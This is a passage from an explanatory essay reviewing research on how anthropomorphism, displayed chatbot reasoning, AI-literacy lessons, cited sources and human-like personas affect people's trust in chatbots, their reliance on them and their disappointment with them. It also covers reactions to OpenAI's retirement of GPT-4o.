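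Gupta and Chauhan found that the link between anthropomorphism and trust was stronger in Eastern cultures and weaker in more individualistic ones. This appears to conflict with the Japanese result, but both could be true if Japanese people who see a chatbot as human-like trust it more, while emojis and a name do little to make them see it that way.

Culture may also influence which human qualities people see in machines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes research by Spatola and colleagues on robots and animism, the belief that objects or places have a spirit. East Asian participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more likely to see thought in a robot, but not emotion, while Western participants with such beliefs were more likely to see emotion, but not thought. If people trust machines more for their apparent intelligence than for their apparent feelings,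 animism could affect trust among East Asian users but not Western ones.

### Chatbots that show their "thinking"

Many chatbots display text about their "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 Americans to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Before the chatbot gave advice, some participants saw a panel for five seconds with a statement of caring intentions, such as aiming to give the user a safe and supportive environment. Others saw a statement about expert knowledge, and a third group saw no panel. The researchers generated the advice with the same instructions for everyone, so the "thinking" had no influence on it.

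People who saw the caring statements rated the chatbot as warmer (4.71 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale) and more empathetic than those who saw none. Those who saw the expert statements gave it higher scores for "understanding and trust" (72 against 62 out of 100), but only one of the four questions in that score was about trust. The caring statements did not reliably raise this score, and neither kind reliably raised ratings of competence.

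Part of the effect may have come from the pause, since only people who saw a panel had to wait the extra five seconds. Several said the chatbot seemed to be taking time over their problem. But the pause cannot explain why the caring and expert statements had different effects. The caring statements also put some people off. One participant said the chatbot tried to express sympathy "but it felt fake", and another expected more personal advice than it gave.

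In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants judged 40 job candidates, first alone and then after seeing a recommendation from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some also saw brief or extensive reasoning, while the rest saw the words "AI is thinking" in place of reasoning. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, participants also saw a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

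People who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more often, even when they had important information that the AI lacked. For the second 20 candidates, they agreed 81.3% of the time with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning, compared with 77.3% without any. The personality ratings improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw brief reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw extensive reasoning.

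Chen, Gao and Liang infer that the reasoning led people to trust the AI too much and neglect their own knowledge. This is plausible, but part of the difference arose because the reasoning had already slightly improved people's accuracy on the first 20 candidates, which left them less room to improve afterwards. Their accuracy had improved because they rightly followed an AI that used the shared information better than they did. The researchers did not ask whether participants saw a mind in the AI, so people may simply have found its arguments convincing, as they might find those in a textbook.

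Reasoning text can also reveal a model's uncertainty. *ReTrace* (2025), a small test of ways to present this text, found that some participants became more doubtful after reading a model's repeated checks and hesitations. Most others said they became less doubtful, because they felt they understood how the model had reached its answer. The questions were easy and nearly all the participants judged the answers correctly, so the test does not show whether the doubters would be better at catching a wrong answer.

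## Whether knowing how a chatbot works leads people to use it better

Teachers, researchers and critics of human-like language often hope that people who understand how chatbots work will use them better. In trials, short lessons on how chatbots work have tended to make people warier of chatbots in general, but there is less evidence that they help people spot wrong answers. The video that presented chatbots as machines made viewers warier only of answers that contradicted themselves. Giving people sources they can check, or practice in judging a chatbot's answers, looks more promising.

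### Agreement and accuracy

Suppose that Ana and Ben answer the same 100 two-choice questions with the help of an AI that gets 80 of them right.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers adopted (out of 80) | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong AI answers adopted (out of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| Agreement with the AI | 84% | 84% |
| Correct final answers | 88 | 76 |

Anyone who rejects a wrong answer to a two-choice question ends up with the right one, so

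score = right answers adopted + wrong answers rejected

which is 76 + 12 = 88 for Ana and 70 + 6 = 76 for Ben. Both agree with the AI equally often, but Ana uses it well, and Ben would have done better by copying it every time. Agreement alone therefore does not measure good use. Researchers need two other figures: over-reliance, the share of wrong answers that a person adopts (40% for Ana, 70% for Ben), and under-reliance, the share of right answers that a person rejects (5% and 12.5%).

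General suspicion does not improve the score either. If someone who copies every answer becomes warier and rejects ten at random, about eight of those will have been right and two wrong, so the score falls from 80 to 74. With an AI that gets 95 answers right, rejecting ten at random would lower the score by nine points. Looking up the ten answers instead would take time but would not lower the score.

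### Knowing how and knowing when

A chatbot predicts the next word whether it is right or wrong, so knowing this does not help Ana tell right answers from wrong ones. She needs to know the system's error boundary, which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose 15 of the AI's 20 errors are among 25 questions about recent events, and Ana has time to look up 25 answers. If she picks them at random, she will correct about five errors and finish with 85 correct answers. If she checks the questions about recent events, she will correct 15 and finish with 95.

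Ana can learn this boundary from experience without knowing why it exists. But people can work out other boundaries from some facts about how a system works. For example, someone who knows that a model's weights stay fixed while people use it can infer that a chatbot without web search will be unreliable about last week's news.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge fictional factory products with an AI's advice. People found the AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, easier to learn if a simple rule described it and the AI failed consistently whenever the rule applied. A chatbot's boundary is harder to learn in both respects. Chatbots answer many kinds of questions, and because they pick words partly at random, they may get a question wrong once and right the next time. Companies also replace the models,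 which can move the boundary.

An older experiment tested whether people can learn how a system works at all. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio station that recommended music and let them steer it, for example by telling it to prefer garage rock. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on using it. Half of them had another 15 minutes on how it chose songs, including how it judged that two artists were similar and where it got its descriptions of them. The researchers then measured the soundness of each person's mental model, meaning its accuracy, with six multiple-choice questions:

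soundness = sum over the six questions of (correctness × confidence)

Correctness was 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and confidence ran from 1 to 4, so a wrong answer lowered the score more when it was given with more confidence.

The people who had the longer tutorial scored higher that day and five days later. Using the radio in between did not reliably improve either group's score. But the people who had the shorter tutorial grew more confident that they understood the system, from 4.5 out of 7 to 5.25 on the last day.

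Sounder mental models did not lead to more satisfaction with the music, and soundness explained only 2% of the variation in satisfaction. People whose models improved most over the five days were somewhat more likely to think that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in this opinion. Knowledge could help here because users could adjust the radio. A user who knew that it matched artists by the words people use about them could work out that "Merseybeat" would guide it better than "oldies". The radio played songs that people liked or disliked, rather than giving answers that could be wrong, so the experiment could not test whether knowledge helps people catch errors.

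### Lessons about LLMs

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested a short lesson on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. One randomly chosen group read a general introduction to ChatGPT. The other group also read that ChatGPT is a statistical model trained to predict the next token, saw screenshots of its mistakes and received advice on using it. Each student then worked through eight math puzzles shown with answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, four of which were wrong.

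| | Introduction only | Introduction and lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Good decisions (right answers adopted or wrong ones rejected) | 62.5% | 57.2% |

The last row follows from the other two. The students who read the lesson rejected nearly twice as many right answers as the other students, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also adopted slightly fewer wrong answers, but with so few students, the lesson's true effect on over-reliance could be anything from a fall of 27 percentage points to a rise of 13. The trial therefore does not show whether such a lesson reduces over-reliance, although the paper's title states that it does not.

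Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson simply made students wary, because wariness should have reduced over-reliance too. But both rates moved in the direction wariness would produce, and the trial was too small to rule out this explanation.

Students could have caught many of the mistakes without knowing anything about LLMs. One wrong answer gave an object a weight of minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted it. Across both groups, students rejected 69 of the 144 wrong answers, but solved the puzzle themselves in only 22 of those 69 cases. Current chatbots make far fewer mistakes on puzzles written for 13-year-olds, so students who habitually reject their answers would now reject correct ones more often.

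A longer lesson with practice had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 French pupils who attended a two-hour workshop with 40 who did not, all aged 13 to 15. The workshop explained how LLMs produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then worked in small groups, predicting whether a chatbot would answer a question well, trying it, judging the answer and rewording the question.

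Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, each with a suggested question to ask. The researchers had left important information out of half the suggestions without telling anyone. When pupils used one of these poor suggestions, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop pupils used fewer of the poor suggestions (51.5% against 66.7%) but nearly as many of the good ones (74.4% against 79.2%), which is closer to Ana's behavior than to general suspicion. Their final answers averaged 11.38 out of 20, against 10.29 for the other pupils.

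School timetables decided which classes attended the workshop, so the pupils who attended may already have been better at science. The workshop both explained LLMs and gave pupils practice, and the comparison cannot show which helped. Pupils' self-ratings, such as how well they knew ChatGPT's limits, did not predict their scores (correlation 0.01), so asking people whether they understand chatbots is a poor substitute for watching them use one.

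Other researchers have tested whether learning about LLMs makes people harder to persuade. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, had 141 Americans play the part of a model in training by guessing next tokens, imitating sample answers and choosing the reply that human feedback would favor. Another 133 people watched a video on the history of AI. Each participant then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them for no specific cause, or recommended hotels while promoting certain ones.

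The odds that a participant gave in were 42% lower after the role-play than after the video. If half of the video group had given in, about 37% of the role-play group would have done so. The true reduction in the odds could be as small as 4% or as large as 65%. The tutorial also included examples of manipulation, so its effect may not come from the explanation of training. The result does not show better judgment, because people gave in less often to both the genuine charity and the baseless request. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so lower trust does not explain the difference.

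Simply telling people to be suspicious seems to work badly. In an experiment by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau, people classified images with advice from an AI that the researchers made less and less accurate. Calls for skepticism did not improve people's performance and tended to worsen it, according to *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, a page by TRR 318, the German research group that ran the project.

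Wanting to be right helps only a little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people could ask a model that the researchers had chosen because it was usually wrong on their questions. They answered 9% of the questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without AI. Paying them for accuracy raised their score to 16%.

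Training can also improve the advice people get. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people ranked items in survival scenarios and then discussed their rankings with a chatbot. After training in how to word their requests, people received advice that copied fewer of their errors. For some participants, this training focused on chatbots' tendency to please. But the training did not stop the errors from spreading, and the researchers doubt that teaching users is enough without changes to the chatbots.

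### People who know less about AI

As Bender and Inie note, people who know less about AI tend to be more willing to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this in cross-country data and six further studies, although most people expect the opposite. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities. They did not think AI more capable or more ethical, or fear it less, any of which might have explained their greater willingness to use it.

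This finding could support teaching people how AI works, since a person in awe of a chatbot may not check its answers. But Tully and colleagues studied how willing people are to use AI, not how well they use it. Somebody who thinks a chatbot is magical and asks it only easy questions may do better than an expert who refuses to use it. Lessons that make AI seem less magical may reduce use without making it more appropriate.

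Knowledge can also make people overconfident. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, people who used ChatGPT generally overestimated how well they had done, and those with more AI literacy overestimated by more. Kulesza and colleagues found that people who had been taught less became more confident without understanding more, so confidence seems to be a poor sign of competence whether people know a little or a lot.

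### Explanations and sources

Aids built into a chatbot's answers may help people who know nothing about LLMs. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 Americans eight hard two-choice questions, with answers from a fictional LLM that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The explanations were arguments for the answer and did not necessarily describe how a model had reached it.

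The first two columns of figures show how often people agreed with the LLM. The third shows the resulting share of correct answers. The last shows what that share would be if people agreed at the same rates with a system that was right 90% of the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct overall | Correct if the AI were right 90% of the time |
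|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People often agreed with wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources led to more appropriate reliance, making people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. With an LLM that was right half the time, sources alone gave the best results. The last column suggests that explanations would be more valuable with a more accurate system, because the answers they persuaded people to accept would usually be right. That assumes people would accept answers at the same rates, which Kim and colleagues did not test.

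The sources helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a link got 37.0% of the questions right, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. The links were also real and mostly accurate, unlike the citation in *Mata*. Even so, adding links to a wrong answer raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

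People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Spotting this contradiction takes arithmetic and attention, but no knowledge of LLMs. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

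In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI* describes similar results for numerical estimates. Explanations made people give ChatGPT's advice more weight, except when the explanation suggested that the advice was poor. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that findings on explanations still conflict overall, and cites evidence that telling users how uncertain a model is reduces over-reliance.

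Some software adapts its explanations to the user. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people answered test questions with help from an LLM. The program gave arguments for its answer when a person's trust was low and arguments against it when trust was high. Under-reliance among people with low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and over-reliance among people with high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. This method doesn't require teaching people about LLMs, but the program needs a current measure of each person's trust.

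People do not always welcome or benefit from more information about how an answer was produced. Degachi and colleagues tested four search interfaces. The first showed only the answer, and the next three added, in turn, a list of sources, the search query, and a note saying whether the answer appeared in the sources. Average satisfaction was 5.00, 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 out of 7, respectively. Everyone used the interfaces in the same order, so fatigue may explain part of the drop.

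Participants liked the sources and used them to check answers. One participant, who was searching for information about mushrooms, found an unrelated link and decided to check all the others. But the additional details helped people interpret the system only if they already had a fairly complete mental model of it. An interface that shows how a chatbot works may therefore be least useful to people who know little about chatbots.

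### Underrating a word predictor

A mechanistic account can also lead people to expect too little. Lin warns that people who believe a model is "just autocomplete" may dismiss what it can do when connected to other software. One of Lin's examples is an Association for Psychological Science policy warning that LLMs can produce text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin would instead ask what instructions and tools produced the text and how it was checked against primary sources.

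The harm from underestimating a chatbot is easy to overlook, because nobody sees the answer a person would have got by accepting its help. In *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students using ChatGPT on quizzes, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly in 46 of about 315 attempts, and followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer in 13. Someone who takes "it only predicts the next word" to mean "it cannot do arithmetic" or "it cannot reason about my code" would make the first kind of mistake, and these beliefs are increasingly wrong about current systems.

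The evidence favors knowledge that is specific enough to help people decide which answers to check. This includes whether the chatbot has searched for an answer, how recent its information is, and whether it tends to agree with opinions the user has stated. Users can learn much of this by trying a chatbot on questions they can already answer, and by testing it again when the company changes the model. Some mechanistic facts are also worth teaching because they point to particular errors, as Omar's account did with the *Mata* citation.

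Direct evidence for this conclusion is thin. The French workshop and the Estonian lesson each taught both how LLMs work and which kinds of answers tend to be wrong, and the Estonian lesson was only a few minutes of reading, without practice. To separate the effects, researchers could teach each topic to a different group, give both groups the same amount of practice, and measure over-reliance and under-reliance separately. They would need a current chatbot that is right about as often as people find in ordinary use, because a test in which half the answers are wrong hides the harm of being suspicious of every answer, including correct ones.

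## Whether human-like expectations lead to disappointment

People who think of a chatbot as a person may expect more than it can do, and then feel let down. In experiments with older chatbots, this happened mainly to customers who were already angry. In another experiment, people judged a company less harshly for the same failure when its chatbot was human-like. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, users who protested wrote more often about losing a companion than a work tool.

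### From expectation to disappointment

Suppose a store's chatbot introduces itself as Maya and says it would love to help. A customer whose wedding present arrived broken expects Maya to see the urgency and make an exception, as a human assistant could. The chatbot sends a link to the returns policy. Psychologists call this gap between the help the customer expected and the help they got an expectation violation. The customer may blame Maya or the store, trust the chatbot less, switch to typing short keywords, or leave. If the same program had called itself "Automated Returns", the customer would probably have expected a link and minded less.

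In *Understanding how chatbots work*, Ordemann, Skjuve and colleagues (2021) watched and interviewed 16 people who used two customer-service chatbots. They found that two kinds of mental model guided what people did, one human-oriented and one technology-oriented. So some people apply expectations of human staff to a chatbot, though the sample is too small to estimate how many.

The rival prediction is that people forgive a human-like system more readily. A user who thinks of the chatbot as a person can excuse a wrong answer as the kind of mistake anyone makes, but would take a wrong answer from a calculator to mean that it is broken.

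Two older theories about expectations also disagree, and Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, tested them against each other. Contrast theory holds that people judge an experience by how far it exceeds or falls short of what they expected. Assimilation theory holds that people see what they expect to see, so high expectations improve the rating. A single formula can express both:

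rating = performance + *w* × (expectation − performance)

Contrast theory predicts that people's ratings shift away from what they expected (negative *w*), and assimilation theory predicts that ratings shift toward it (positive *w*). Suppose a chatbot's performance deserves 5 out of 7, and the shift is a quarter of the gap between expectation and performance. If *w* is −0.25, someone who expected a 6 rates it 4.75, and someone who expected a 3 rates it 5.5. If *w* is +0.25, they rate it 5.25 and 4.5.

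### Toddlers and executives

Early evidence came from interviews about voice assistants. As Khadpe and colleagues recount, Luger and Sellen found in 2016 that people who kept running into an assistant's limits ended up using it only for menial tasks. Jokes that developers had hidden in the assistants added to the disappointment by raising people's hopes of what else the assistants could do. Interviews could not show whether the expectations caused the disappointment, or how much of it they caused.

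Khadpe and colleagues ran an experiment in which 260 people planned a trip from Montreal with what they believed was an AI agent. The researchers first described the agent with a metaphor, such as a toddler (warm but not competent) or a shrewd executive (competent but not warm). A human operator typed all the replies without knowing which metaphor the participant had seen.

People who read a metaphor suggesting that the agent had low competence found it more usable, and were more eager to adopt it and cooperate with it, than people who read one suggesting high competence. Contrast theory therefore better predicted the effect of competence. Assimilation theory was the better predictor for warmth, since people who expected a warm agent liked it more and talked to it for longer. In a second study, people's desire to adopt the agent fell quickly as the metaphor suggested greater competence.

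This does not show that human-like descriptions disappoint people, because "toddler" and "executive" are both human-like descriptions and the chatbot described as a toddler did better. The harm came from promising competence, which a mechanistic description such as "a supercomputer for your travel plans" could also do.

Companies still have a reason to promise competence, because in a third study, people who had not yet used the agent were more interested in trying it when the metaphor suggested competence and warmth. A modest description may therefore attract fewer users but leave them more satisfied.

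### Angry customers

Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021) note in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions* that companies sometimes pass a program off as a human. But a program can raise expectations without deceiving anyone. In one experiment in *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022), people who chatted with a program that had a name and a face were nearly certain it was automated.

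Crolic and colleagues first analyzed 461,689 conversations from 2016 and 2017 between a phone company's customers and its chatbot, which had a name, a cartoon portrait and a page listing its likes and dislikes. Customers who used angry words gave the chatbot lower ratings the more often they called it by name, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger. Using the name is a weak sign that a customer saw the chatbot as a person, since angry people can use a name sarcastically. Some customers also became angry because of the chatbot.

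Four experiments avoided these problems by assigning people at random. Participants imagined a problem with a camera they wanted for a trip. To make some of them angry, the researchers added long waits and transfers between staff. Participants then chatted either with "Jamie", which had a face and said "I", or with "the Automated Customer Service Center", which followed the same script. The table gives average ratings, on a five-point scale for satisfaction and seven-point scales for the rest.

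| Participants | What they rated | Jamie | Automated center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | Satisfaction with the chatbot | 2.09 | 2.58 |
| Sad | Satisfaction with the chatbot | 2.53 | 1.90 |
| Angry, problem left unresolved | The company | 4.28 | 5.06 |
| Angry | Intention to buy | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Angry, no warning | The company | 3.90 | 4.63 |
| Angry, warned not to expect much | The company | 4.32 | 4.25 |

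People whose story contained no long waits or evasive staff rated the two versions about equally, and so did angry people whose problem the chatbot solved.

To measure disappointment, Crolic and colleagues asked people before the chat how much they expected the chatbot to do for them, and afterwards how much it had done:

expectation violation = expectation before − assessment after

The gap was 1.62 for Jamie (5.50 − 3.88) and 0.85 for the automated center (4.94 − 4.09). It was about as large for calm people as for angry ones, but only the angry ones became less willing to buy from the company after dealing with Jamie. Anger seems to affect what people do about their disappointment more than how disappointed they are.

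The evidence that angry customers punish a human-like chatbot is stronger than the evidence for why they do. The researchers estimated that expectations accounted for 0.07 points of the 0.84-point difference in intention to buy. Several key results were only just statistically significant, although the same pattern appeared in each experiment.

The warning in the last row told people that the chatbot was "just a bot" and that they should not get their hopes too high. It removed Jamie's disadvantage but did not improve opinions of the company overall. Opinions of Jamie's company rose by 0.42 points, while opinions of the automated center's company fell by 0.38.

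### Forgiving a human-like chatbot

Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, in *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, found the opposite pattern. They showed 286 business students a chat in which a restaurant's agent failed to book a table, then asked how strongly they would avoid the restaurant, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.31 when the agent was a human employee, 5.62 for a human-like chatbot and 5.95 for a machine-like one. The human-like chatbot made students less inclined to avoid the restaurant than the machine-like one did, but all three groups wanted to stay away.

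The two chatbots differed reliably only when the booking was for an important occasion, a wedding anniversary (5.61 against 6.02). In a later experiment, participants showed less avoidance when a human-like chatbot chatted sociably, with phrases such as "Yes, Dear. Happy to help", than when it kept to the task.

The two sets of experiments may conflict because participants had different experiences before the chat. Crolic and colleagues' angry customers had already been treated badly by the company, and the chatbot was one more obstacle. Kuanr and colleagues' students were reading about a first failure. Sad people in Crolic and colleagues' work also preferred Jamie, so a friendly manner may comfort upset people and irritate those looking for someone to blame. Nobody has tested this by varying both the earlier grievance and the chatbot's design in one experiment with the same measures.

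Evidence from ordinary use suggests that how a chatbot handles mistakes also matters. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates' conversations between December 2022 and January 2024. Apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor that a student would use it more the following week, ahead of success at any kind of task. Students who got frustrated or had to keep rewording their requests were more likely to stop using it. Refusals at the outset did at least as much damage as errors.

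Ammari and colleagues explain this by the satisfaction of seeing a breakdown acknowledged and repaired, which fits the forgiveness prediction. However, a chatbot usually apologizes after a complaint, and students who complain may already be more committed than those who close the window. An apology is also poor evidence that anything has been repaired, since the chatbot in the earlier leap-year example would apologize for a correct answer.

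### Living with errors

Viana and colleagues' interviews show how people respond to months or years of chatbot errors. Of the 36 graduate students, 35 described made-up output and 25 said their trust had eroded, but only one did not use chatbots at all. Twenty-two gave them up for particular tasks. One stopped asking for research papers because the chatbot kept inventing them and checking took as long as searching. A chatbot advised another, a biologist, to sterilize live frogs with ethanol, which would have killed them. Most students (33) justified their continued use by limiting it to tasks such as tedious plotting code, where a mistake would do little harm.

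The researchers describe a cycle in which a failure reveals a risk, and the user finds a way to limit it and then justifies accepting whatever risk is left. The next unfamiliar failure starts the cycle again. They suggest that thinking of the chatbot as a person helps users justify the remaining risk, since they can excuse an error as a human mistake, and that this may lead them to rely on it too much.

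The study did not measure forgiveness, and a human-like view did not prevent students from losing trust. Of the 36 students, 25 expressed such a view and 25 reported losing trust, so at least 14 did both. Continued use does not necessarily mean that students forgave the chatbot, because they had other reasons to keep using it. Seventeen mentioned the demands of their institution, and 29 mentioned the time they saved.

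### Strange answers

Some failures contradict a person's whole idea of the system. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, had 20 people use ChatGPT 3.5 and see it produce meaningless replies. Participants with a computer science background or long experience of LLMs saw these replies as errors. Novices thought that ChatGPT was acting on its own. It had seemed a polite and soothing companion, but some came to see it as an unfamiliar "alien", and others as a human-like being that might be hostile to people.

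A human-like account can lead to fear rather than forgiveness or ordinary disappointment. People who believe that somebody is behind the words would need to explain nonsense by that person's state of mind, and fear is a reasonable response to a stranger who suddenly stops making sense. The experienced users had a simpler explanation and could carry on.

The study cannot separate the effects of knowledge and experience, because the participants who read the nonsense as an error differed from the others in both. Current chatbots rarely produce meaningless text and are more likely to surprise people with an action, such as deleting files. A novice could again take this for the chatbot's own decision. It is less certain that experienced users would still call it an error, since the commands may follow sensibly from what the model wrote beforehand.

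### When a company replaces the chatbot

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On August 7, 2025, the company replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. Protests spread on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. The company permanently retired it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

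Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% said they depended on it for work. One user, who had named their chatbot Rui, wrote "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another called GPT-4o a partner in their creative business and said its removal without notice was a huge blow.

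A later and larger collection has a similar mixture. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gathered 61,846 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026, and used an LLM to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its replies, 29% appealed to users' rights, and 28% said it was irreplaceable. A post could count towards two reasons.

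These figures describe people who used a protest hashtag, not ChatGPT's users in general. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief for an audience. The posts are better evidence of what kinds of disappointment exist than of how common they are.

Disappointment over a replaced model differs from disappointment over an error. Users who expected a right answer and got a wrong one can check it, correct it or avoid that kind of question in future. When a familiar model is replaced, users who expected it to stay the same cannot get it back through any answer from the new one. "I don't care if your new model is smarter," one of Lai's users wrote. Blame also falls on the company. The most common theme in Wu's collection, in 15% of the intelligible posts, was how OpenAI had handled the replacement and whether people could trust the company.

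Lai found that 52% of posts describing the change as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice, though only 31 posts used such strong words. Those 31 posts were no more likely to express grief. People can therefore resent losing a choice without seeing a mind in the model.

Users often mixed the two disappointments. One Reddit post paraphrased in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) praised GPT-4o's sharp criticism of the user's fiction and complained that GPT-5 had made things up and "pretended" to have read a story. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and an English-speaking user who found that the new version struggled with reasoning.

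Users also don't always correctly identify what has changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "robotic", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT models, reports that empathy was not the difference, as its title indicates. If this is right, people were reacting to something else, perhaps the tone or the handling of sensitive subjects.

How people think of a companion also affects how they cope with losing it. Lai describes earlier research on Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Some users thought of their companion as portable and tried to recreate it on another service, while others thought it existed only in that app and mourned it as a death. The user who wrote about Rui also mourned, and had some reason to. The company can carry over a chatbot's name and its notes about the user, but a model with different weights will produce different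 replies. The user's belief about Rui was both human-like and mechanistic, and the mechanistic part made the loss harder to accept.

### What better chatbots change

None of the experiments on metaphors and angry customers used an LLM. Crolic and colleagues expected the disadvantage of human-like chatbots to disappear once chatbots performed well enough, though they did not think this would happen soon. Their result for solved problems supports the prediction, and current chatbots can solve many requests that the scripted ones could not. Fewer customers should therefore reach the point where a chatbot's name and face make things worse.

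Better performance may not prevent disappointment, however. The agent in Khadpe and colleagues' study was played by a person, and people still rated it lower when the metaphor describing it had raised expectations too high. If companies raise their promises as fast as their models improve, the gap between expectation and experience will remain. Extra details in Degachi and colleagues' search interfaces made that gap steadier but lowered satisfaction, so even accurate expectations do not guarantee satisfied users.

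Rarer errors may also be more surprising. In information theory, the surprise of an event is log₂(1/*p*), where *p* is the probability the person gave it. Suppose a user knows how often a chatbot is wrong and asks it 100 questions. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the user will see about ten errors with a surprise of 3.3 bits each, or 33 in total. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the user will see about one error, with a surprise of 6.6 bits. Errors are ten times rarer, but total surprise falls only fivefold because each error is twice as surprising. Surprise is not the same as disappointment, but this suggests that a more accurate chatbot would disappoint users less often and more sharply.

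What people expect from AI may matter more than how much they expect. In Cheng and colleagues' study, the metaphors people used for AI became warmer between 2023 and 2024 but implied slightly less competence. People who expect kindness more than accuracy will forgive some errors but quickly notice a change of tone. If so, the reaction to GPT-4o's removal would be a better guide to future disappointments than the experiments with broken cameras, though the protests came from devoted users rather than the general public, who supplied the metaphors.

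Disappointment is also an unreliable sign of error, because people are disappointed only by mistakes they notice. As chatbots improve, users have less reason to check their answers, and the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.
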